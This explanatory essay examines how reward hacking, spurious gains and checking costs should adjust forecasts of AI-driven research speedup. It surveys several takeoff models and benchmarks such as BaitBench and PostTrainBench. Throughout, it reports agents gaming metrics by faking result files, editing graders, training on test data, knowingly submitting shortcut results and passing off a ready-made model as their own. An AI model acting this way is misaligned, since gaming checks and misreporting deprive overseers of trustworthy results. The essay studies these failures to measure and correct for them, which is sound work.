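# How much metric gaming and checking costs should reduce forecasts of AI research speedup

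## What is a research speedup multiplier, and how can a gamed metric inflate it?

Researchers at the leading AI companies use their newest models to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the next models, and each generation takes over tasks that the last could not do. This creates a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters discussed how far the loop could go. They broadly agreed that such an explosion is possible but disagreed about how likely it is. Some expected rapid progress towards full automation, and others expected a plateau much earlier.

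The research speedup multiplier is how many times faster AI software progress goes because of AI help, with computing power held fixed. "Software" here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capability. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) expresses the multiplier as the number of weeks a company without AI help would need to match one week of progress with it. If the company would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others often measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory that halves the computing power needed for a given result doubles its effective compute with the same training compute.

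A multiplier above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because good ideas also get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by a small forecasting group, includes both the speedup from AI and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. One early milestone in the simulation is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. After that point, faster coding helps less and less, and further acceleration depends mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and interpreting their results. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. In other runs, the acceleration dies out and further progress requires more computing power.

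All of this assumes that the measured progress is real. Some of it may come from gamed metrics, gains that do not hold up, or work that takes as much effort to check as it saves. Goodhart friction is the share of apparent research speedup that disappears for these reasons.

### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

Public claims about AI speeding up research mix three quantities. Coding uplift is how many times faster coding goes with AI help. Researcher uplift is how many times as much a researcher produces with AI help, across coding and all other tasks. The research speedup multiplier is how many times faster the software itself progresses with AI help. Each is normally smaller than the one before.

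Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that figure is taken at face value, and a researcher spends half the working week on coding both before and after, coding uplift is 8. Suppose AI does nothing for the other half of the week, which goes on thinking, designing experiments, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, works through this case with the standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs at once, and gets a researcher uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Researcher uplift is lower than coding uplift because extra code adds less and less when the thinking that goes with it has not grown.

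If every researcher in the laboratory gets that uplift of 2.8, the laboratory still has the same chips, so its experiment compute (the computing power it spends on trying out research ideas) does not grow. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* models software progress as the product of labour raised to the power 0.55 and experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling both would double the rate of progress, but multiplying labour alone by 2.8 makes software progress only about 1.8 times as fast, even though coding became eight times as fast. AI progress as a whole becomes about 1.5 times as fast if, as the same essay supposes, a third of it comes from larger training runs.

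The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which turns the 1.8 into a range of about 1.4 to 2.1. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a larger drop from coding speedup to research speedup at a later stage. They expected coding about a hundred times faster to speed up research about five times, since teams would still have to wait for experiments to run and argue over what the results meant.

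All of this shrinkage would occur even if every line of code were correct and every reported result sound, so none of it is Goodhart friction. A forecast that starts from a multiplier of 1.8 already accounts for thinking time and scarce chips, and reducing it again for those bottlenecks would double-count them.

### How a score comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. AI research is vulnerable to this because much of it is judged by metrics such as test-set error, benchmark accuracy and training time. Automated research relies on such metrics even more. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual task, in which an agent gets an environment with code, data and tools and is told to improve a metric. At the end, a program scores what the agent has left in the environment.

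Reward hacking means raising that score in a way its designers did not intend, without achieving the goal the score is meant to measure. Examples listed by Li and colleagues include agents that write fake result files, add the test data to the training data, or edit the grading program to keep the best of several runs instead of averaging them. One agent, assigned to make a language model serve requests faster, returned dummy text during the timing test. Measured throughput rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens (word fragments) per second, an apparent improvement of nearly half. Starting from an existing trained model, or using less computing power while still doing the real task, counts as legitimate work. A hack and a legitimate improvement can produce the same score, so someone has to check how the agent achieved it.

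A spurious gain is a measured improvement that disappears on fresh data, at larger scale or in real use, whether or not anyone cheated. Selection alone can produce one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates will on average play worse than their height suggests. Similarly, an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the one with the best score is selecting partly for luck. METR (2026) saw this when it set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The best scores recorded for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 improved steadily, but when METR re-ran their final versions, it found no improvement over the starting point. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8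 did find real speedups, though noise exaggerated those too.

The last term is checking cost: the time, labour and computing power that it takes to find out whether a gain is real.

### One experiment, from idea to adopted change

A researcher at a laboratory that wants to train its language models with less computing power might give an agent a small model and a training script, and ask it to reach a given error level in as few seconds as possible. The agent edits the script, times the result and tries again, about 300 times overnight. In the morning it reports that it has cut training time by 8 per cent.

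The laboratory has gained nothing yet. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the usual route, in which a team debugs an idea at tiny scale, tests the better versions at small scale, scales up the ones that survive, and finally builds the best into the main training run. Only that last step adds to effective compute, and the 8 per cent in the morning's report can be lost at three points before then.

Agents may game the score. Li and colleagues report that agents in the speedrun froze parts of the model or stopped training as soon as it reached the target, and METR's researchers needed the contest's human maintainer to tell these brittle gains from real ones. One defence is a hidden test, which *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses in prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. Records from the same user or device appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can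 look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. This lookup does not help on the hidden test, which has new users, so the drop from the public score to the hidden one shows how much of the gain was false.

A gain can also be real where the agent found it but fail to transfer. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned small image classifiers, then models about four times the size on a harder dataset. Training on blended images hurt the small models by 0.68 percentage points and helped the large ones by 0.77. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and re-tested them only after a person prompted it to. A spurious gain can therefore be worse than no gain, because later experiments build on it. A prominent Anthropic result had a similar weakness. Two human researchers studying how to get a weaker model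 to supervise a stronger one closed 23 per cent of a performance gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, but the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Gains do sometimes transfer, however. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the software surrounding a language model, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge each version. The final version also beat the original when two much stronger models ran it on a set of optimisation problems. On a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, the gains were smaller, and for the strongest model they were too small to distinguish from chance.

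Finally, checking may take up the time saved. Anthropic reports that as its staff pushed more code, human review became a new bottleneck. The amount of checking needed varies greatly between experiments. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, though the timings are noisy and a fair test has to average many of them. METR notes that researchers may not know whether a new method of training the largest models works until they have spent millions of dollars on computing.

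A hypothetical example shows how the losses combine. Suppose a human team takes ten working days to produce one improvement that reaches the main training run. With agents, the team has ten candidate improvements after ten days, an apparent speedup of 10. Two turn out to be gamed and three fail at scale, leaving five improvements and a speedup of 5. If the team must then spend a day checking each of the ten candidates, the five improvements take twenty days and the speedup falls to 2.5. If the team can instead check one batch while the agents work on the next, it gets five improvements every ten days and the speedup returns to 5. With this overlap, checking lowers the speedup only if it takes longer than the agents need to produce a batch.

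The ten days that the human team needed without AI include time spent on false starts and checks. People also mistake noise for real gains, and their small-scale findings can also fail at large scale. Because the multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, only errors beyond the usual human rate count as friction. An estimate of the multiplier based on lines of code or researchers' impressions may still include all the false gains, whereas one based on how much the finished models improved already excludes them.

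### Level, growth rate and ceiling

Friction can act on a forecast in three ways. A level discount lowers today's speedup by a fixed share but doesn't change its later growth, so each milestone arrives somewhat later. With a growth-rate discount, the speedup may start where the forecasters put it but rises more slowly, perhaps because checking gets harder as the agents' work gets more ambitious. More distant milestones are then delayed more. A ceiling discount caps the speedup. Past the cap, better agents get better scores but don't make research faster, and a milestone that needs a larger speedup than the cap allows can't be reached this way.

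The simplest forecast in the AI Futures Project's second-quarter 2026 update shows where each discount would apply. It starts from present coding uplift, assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady pace, and calculates when uplift will be high enough for an Automated Coder. A level discount lowers the starting point, a growth-rate discount lengthens the doubling time, and a ceiling may stop the curve short of its target. One of the group's forecasters says AI's unreliability has been holding uplift down all along, so the trend should already include it, which is an argument against a further level discount. The forecaster also acknowledges that the trend could slow if technical skill improves faster than reliability, which might justify a growth-rate discount.

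Heavy metric gaming does not by itself establish a ceiling on what automated research can reach. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes three cases by what happens to the goal as someone pushes the metric to its extreme. In the benign case, the metric gradually loses all correlation with the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the correlation also disappears, and pushing the metric further may bring no progress. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. A laboratory in the benign case can no longer use its metric to choose between two good changes, but it still ends up with good changes. Arguing for a ceiling therefore requires evidence about automated research itself, such as the argument in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026), which disputes that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation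 of AI research.

Redwood Research put researcher uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55 in the spring of 2026, while a staff survey suggested 4. If the 4 had been right, the essay's median forecast for the Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. Most of that shift would come from learning that AI was already further along, and less from expecting faster progress afterwards, so an inflated uplift figure can mislead a forecaster about both current capabilities and future progress. The dispute over Goodhart friction is about whether the inflation is large enough to move forecast dates, and if so, whether by weeks or years.

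## Do the published forecasting models allow for unreal progress?

The best-known models of automated AI research have parameters for coding, research taste and computing power, but none for gamed metrics or the effort of checking results. Some still account for these losses indirectly, because a multiplier based on how much finished AI systems have improved already excludes false gains. Whether a forecast needs a discount for these losses therefore depends on how its multiplier was derived.

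### Multipliers assumed in advance

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The takeoff forecast behind it starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland define this as a system that codes as well as the company's best engineer, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They estimated how many years human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI help or extra training compute, and divided those years by a multiplier that rises with each milestone. The table gives their medians.

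| Step | Years for humans alone | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

At a constant multiplier of 5, the first step would take nearly ten months. The multiplier rises towards 25 during the step, so the median is under four months. The last step completes 95 years of human work in two months, and the 80 per cent range on those 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The method divides human work time by the multiplier, so cutting every multiplier by a fifth makes every step a quarter longer.

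The 5 comes from multiplying several guesses. If coding took almost no effort, a laboratory could use all its chips on its most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), design smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power (1.2 to 2) and run more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI would lack the diversity of a human team, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1. The central value is 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5 while stressing that it was a guess. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought that was too high and settled on 25, because two estimates that drew on surveys of researchers came to 26 and 24.

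Checking counts mostly as a benefit in this calculation. AI coders would reduce waste partly by looking for bugs before each experiment and stopping failed runs early, and the more elaborate experiments would rule out more confounding explanations. Only the diversity penalty resembles friction, since copies that share a blind spot may all accept the same false result. It reduces the 5 by at most a fifth. For the superhuman AI researcher, one of the two survey-based estimates allows for a loss of 5 to 75 per cent, which covers most of the reductions a sceptic might propose.

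The forecast also reflects the difficulty of judging research, but in its estimate of how long the work would take people, not in the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is a scientific problem, which would take people about 2 to 15 years. One possible reason is that a program can run code against test cases but cannot easily tell whether a study contributes to its field.

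By definition, a superhuman coder has to accomplish what the best engineer accomplishes, so an agent that fakes its results doesn't qualify, however well it scores. Gaming would therefore delay the starting date of March 2027 but not change the multiplier of 5.

### Multipliers calculated from their parts

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model replaced these assumed multipliers with calculated ones. At each point in a run, the simulation combines the work of human coders and AI agents into total coding labour. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how much experimenting the company can do, and research taste determines how much it learns from each experiment.

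The first version of the model predicted when an Automated Coder would arrive using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The forecasters extrapolated the horizon and guessed how long it would have to be before a company could do without its human coders. A forecaster who suspects that agents exploit the tests, or fail on messier work, can require a longer horizon, so this guess can account for some of these problems. The guess is also very imprecise, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

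The model can also account for unreal progress through research taste, which includes interpreting results. An agent that keeps mistaking lucky runs for discoveries has poor taste, so it would get a lower multiplier in the model. But the forecasters estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various metrics, and gaming can inflate those metrics too. The estimate matters a good deal after coding is automated. In the median case, if taste alone were improving, each doubling of the speedup would take 20 per cent longer than the one before, but in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get shorter. A modest error about taste can therefore determine whether progress in a simulation accelerates or slows down.

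The forecasters also adjusted the results by hand. Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's median for the Automated Coder, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, which would be worse if synthetic data proved unreliable. Kokotajlo added a year. These adjustments may cover some friction, but neither forecaster specified how much.

With median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, roughly five years later than the old AI 2027 model, which had put it in January 2027. Its makers attributed about two of those years to smaller effects from early automation, and about one year each to updated parameters, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute, which the old model had left out.

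The two years for early automation came from correcting the mathematics. The AI 2027 model had not properly allowed for software gains getting harder to find, so permanently doubling research effort permanently doubled the growth rate. It also assumed much larger speedups between 2025 and the superhuman coder, and half of that excess came from a bug. None of the five years was a deduction for gamed metrics, false gains or checking, so a discount for friction would come on top of them. But it would apply to early multipliers that the forecasters had already cut heavily, so there is less left to remove.

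Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 Kwa published an alternative with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

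f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it grows. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the same staff have fewer tasks to cover as f rises. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further gains get harder. In the second equation, f rises with effective compute, C × S, along an S-shaped curve σ that runs from 0 to 1, and reaches one half when effective compute equals E. Kwa describes the ranges below as educated guesses.

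| Input | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Fraction of tasks AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growing difficulty of software gains (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour (L) | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
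| Computing power (C) | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The median run reaches 99 per cent automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date depends most on β, which sets how steeply difficulty rises, and 1/v, which sets how slowly automation increases as software improves. The other inputs have modest effects. To raise automation from 50 to 73 per cent, the software must become about 4.5 times as efficient if 1/v is 1.5, and about 67 times as efficient if it is 4.2. Kwa found that the date moves beyond 2036 only if automation is slow and difficulty rises steeply.

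In this model, the speedup that AI help gives to research is 1 / (1 − f) raised to the power α. The ranges in the table imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, well below the 0.55 that Redwood Research used for labour. At the middle of those ranges, the multiplier for early 2026 is only 1.06 to 1.16, and it rises to about 2.6 at 99 per cent automation. Much of the remaining progress in the model comes from growth in computing power. Because the modelled speedup from AI in 2026 is so small, discounting it for false gains would hardly change the model's output.

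Friction that slows the rise of f, however, acts like a larger 1/v, one of the two inputs that matter most. The model has no term for checking. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, the task never holds anything up again. If people must still check the AI's work, and checking takes a fraction c of the time the task used to take, the labour speedup is 1 / (1 − f + c × f). With 90 per cent of tasks automated and c at one tenth, the speedup is 5.3 instead of 10. As f approaches 1, the speedup approaches 1/c, so in this example it can never exceed 10 unless checking gets faster.

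f could be read as counting only tasks that need no checking, so that it already accounts for checking. Since f rises towards 1 in every run, the model would then be assuming that the need for human checking will fade.

### Multipliers extrapolated from reported gains

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift as their preferred evidence. With the part of uplift above 1 doubling at a steady pace, the time until an Automated Coder is

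doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 at the time, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the middle of 2028.

Kokotajlo's present uplift of 2 is a compromise between METR's measurement of 1.04 to 1.2 and the 4 reported in Anthropic's staff survey. METR thought its own study was biased downwards, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 2 thus already includes a large discount on what researchers report, though not one specifically for friction. Surveys at Anthropic also showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The three forecasters raised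 this to about 3.5 months because the company's Mythos model was ahead of the long-run trend, and Kokotajlo raised it again to 5, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The full AI Futures Model can base its forecasts on uplift, time horizons or revenue, and each forecaster chose how to weight them. Revenue is the hardest of the three to inflate by gaming a benchmark, since customers have to pay, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company devotes to serving customers. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

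The August version also added the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement becomes useful, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and set a six-month minimum length for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to account for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. Slow checking could be one of those steps, though Halstead does not mention it.

### The strength of the feedback loop

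*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), a paper by nine economists, models the loop without committing to dates. The economists break the loop into separate effects and ask whether together they are strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Two of the nine explain in a METR note that the most uncertain effect is how much more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They list several ways acceleration could stop, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, and skills that help with AI research but little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose. Their list doesn't include gamed metrics or checking, though both would weaken the effect they find hardest to estimate.

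Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, previously built a model that tracks the share of research tasks AI can do. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses a simpler feedback loop. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, leads to more AI research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on experiment compute, and more effort raises the ECI again.

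Errors from inflated benchmarks can cancel out in this calculation. Suppose that doubling research effort raises true capability by 10 points, and that this increases AI labour by half. If gaming makes the gain look like 15 points, the estimated effect of effort on ECI will be 1.5 times too large, and the estimated effect of ECI on labour will be too small by the same factor. The estimate for the whole loop is still correct, but only if labour is measured separately. If the labour estimate comes from researchers who also mistake gamed results for real ones, the loop will look stronger than it is.

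### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while *AI 2027* was being prepared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept its original date partly because 2027 was still his most likely year. Since then the forecasts have moved later once and earlier three times. The milestones in the table differ, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder to reach than an Automated Coder.

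| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New model with weaker early automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
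| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April | Uplift and revenue added as evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that both forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time in April, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change relaxed the parameter that could be used to account for doubts about benchmarks in the model.

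The November revision was the largest move towards earlier dates. It followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, which matches 2^0.8. The figure covers AI progress as a whole, so it implies a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November.

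They responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Requiring the runs also to match a speedup of 1.2 in May pushed the date later, because that speedup implied slower growth than in the typical run. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

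### When past friction is already in the trend

The AI Futures Project's methods since August have all started from observed gains, which supports an argument against any further discount. If agents have been gaming metrics and wasting reviewers' time all along, those losses have already reduced the gains that the forecasters measured. If a constant quarter of the agents' apparent contribution is unreal, for example, the real contribution is three quarters of the apparent one and doubles just as often. A forecaster who measured the real contribution already has the right starting point and growth rate, and subtracting the losses again would count them twice.

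The August revision corrected a similar double count in the opposite direction. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Model treated the present pace of progress as if people had achieved it without AI, then added a speedup from AI. Because AI had already contributed to that pace, the forecast dates were too early. A trend fitted to past progress already includes the effects of both AI's help and friction in that period, so a forecaster should adjust it only for expected changes.

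Growing friction is such a change. Suppose the unreal share rises from 10 to 40 per cent over a year. The surviving share then falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6. If the apparent contribution doubles every 5 months, the real one doubles about every 6.6 months. To keep growth that slow, the surviving share would have to keep shrinking by a third every year, to 0.4 and then to 0.27. If it settles at 0.6, the real contribution goes back to doubling every 5 months, and friction reduces only its level. A sceptic who argues for a lasting discount on the growth rate therefore has to explain why the losses would keep getting worse.

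One possible reason, Halstead suggests in the August update, is that reliability may improve more slowly than technical skill. If the two are gross complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, what Halstead calls "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck on the way to an Automated Coder.

In the extreme case, the scarcer quality alone limits the gain. Suppose that technical skill would allow an uplift of 2 today, and that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months. Reliability would allow an uplift of 3, but its part above 1 doubles only every 10 months. For the first ten months, technical skill is the limit and uplift follows the 5-month trend. At an uplift of 5, reliability becomes the limit and the doubling time rises to 10 months. A curve fitted to the first ten months would not predict this change. Halstead did lower the model's probability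 of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, but for several reasons together.

The same thing could happen when people stop reviewing the work. Today's speedup comes from agents working under engineers who review their code and throw out bad results. At the later milestones in these models, AI systems would replace those reviewers, and a trend measured under supervision can't show how many false gains unsupervised systems would accept.

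Evidence conflicts on whether the gap between test scores and useful work is widening. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from models' ECI scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's test tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at only 2 or 3 times, and reports no rapid growth in it.

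Redwood Research's comparison starts from horizons on the test tasks themselves, while Naam infers those horizons from a broader index, so some of Naam's larger gap may come from the inference. Messy instructions and missing context also lengthen real work without anyone gaming a metric. Naam's figures are still a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat the inferred horizon as the length of real research tasks AI can handle. They are a weaker reason to distrust forecasts based on uplift, which don't use that horizon.

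The argument from the trend also fails if the forecasters fitted their model to inflated data, though how badly depends on whether the inflation is steady. Suppose Anthropic's staff always report twice their true gain, meaning the part above 1. Their reported rise from 1.25 to 4 then corresponds to a true rise from 1.125 to 2.5. Both the reported and true gains grew twelvefold, so the doubling time is still about two months and only the starting level is wrong. Kokotajlo makes this point in defence of the survey evidence. But if the staff reported accurately at first and were reporting twice their true gain by the end, the true rise was from 1.25 to 2.5. The gain then grew only sixfold, with a doubling time of 2.7 months. This drift could occur if agents' mistakes became harder to notice as the agents improved.

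METR's estimate for Anthropic is less vulnerable to inflated self-reports, because it is based partly on the scores of the company's finished models. However, those scores come from well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure and to game. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI accounted for the same 80 per cent of the acceleration, the speedup from AI would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the November forecasters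 would have kept a different set of runs.

Even real progress can bias a fitted model if forecasters credit it to the wrong cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in experiment compute probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration. Improvements from extra chips are real, so they aren't friction, but if forecasters credit them to AI, the modelled feedback loop will be too strong and the forecast dates too early. Davidson notes that doubts about AI's part in the acceleration don't justify returning to the old forecasts. If progress really has become faster and AI labour didn't cause it, then research effort must be producing more progress than he had assumed, which also strengthens the loop. Outsiders can do little to resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of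 it had several plausible interpretations.

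## How often do automated researchers report gains that are not real?

In published experiments, agents gamed their metric in between zero and more than three quarters of runs. The rate depends on the model, its instructions and, most of all, whether the task offers an easy shortcut. Forecasters can't simply subtract this rate from the research speedup, because a gamed run does lasting harm only if the laboratory adopts its result.

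### Tasks with a planted shortcut

The highest rates come from BaitBench, where Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in each of three prediction tasks. Each task uses a table of synthetic data with 50 numerical columns and a target to predict. An agent edits a prediction program and scores it on a public test as often as it likes until time runs out. Prasad and colleagues then score the final program on hidden data that lack the shortcut.

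In one task, an agent can take a shortcut by looking up repeated users. In another, every public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so an agent can copy the answer. Both tasks also contain a real pattern that a program can learn without the shortcut. The remaining task's labels are coin flips, so no program can average more than 50 per cent without cheating, and a good researcher would report that the data contain no signal.

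Seven agents attempted each task with three dataset sizes, from 100 to 100,000 rows. Half the runs included a warning against leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Each agent completed 180 runs, ten for each combination of task, size and warning condition. Two language models judged the runs and on average classified 57.1 per cent of them as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8 per cent. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among its runs that logged experiments, the rate was 46.8 per cent. A third judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, put the overall rate at 59.5 per cent.

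The warning lowered the average rate of gamed runs only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed more runs with the warning than without it. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. For six of the seven agents, at least 88 per cent of the gamed runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 35 per cent of its gamed runs but still submitted the results.

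In the coin-flip task, gamed programs lost a median of 25 percentage points of accuracy between the public test and the hidden one, while the other programs lost half a point. In the other two tasks, the typical prediction error rose by about 1.0 for gamed programs and 0.01 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding which programs were gamed, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But it does mean a laboratory with fresh data could easily catch most gains from gaming.

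The overall rate of 57.1 per cent depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the task with repeated users, 72.5 per cent on the one with near-copies and 16.3 per cent on the one with coin flips. Without the coin-flip task, the overall rate would be 77.5 per cent.

The judges also defined reward hacking broadly, counting a program if it did much better on the public test than on the hidden one, even when its code contained no deliberate exploit. In the runs without a warning, the instructions asked for the best public score and never mentioned that the program would later have to handle new users. A human data scientist with the same instructions might well have used each user's past records. Some of these runs are therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, even though their gains are equally spurious.

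### Tasks where nobody planted one

Rates are lower on tasks closer to real AI research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small raw model, one high-end chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

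A language model audited the code and data from each run. It raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents added in a later round of testing. Most often, an agent had trained on the test questions. Others wrote practice questions modelled on the test, or used public datasets that contained test questions. After repeated failures, one agent submitted a ready-made assistant model as its own work.

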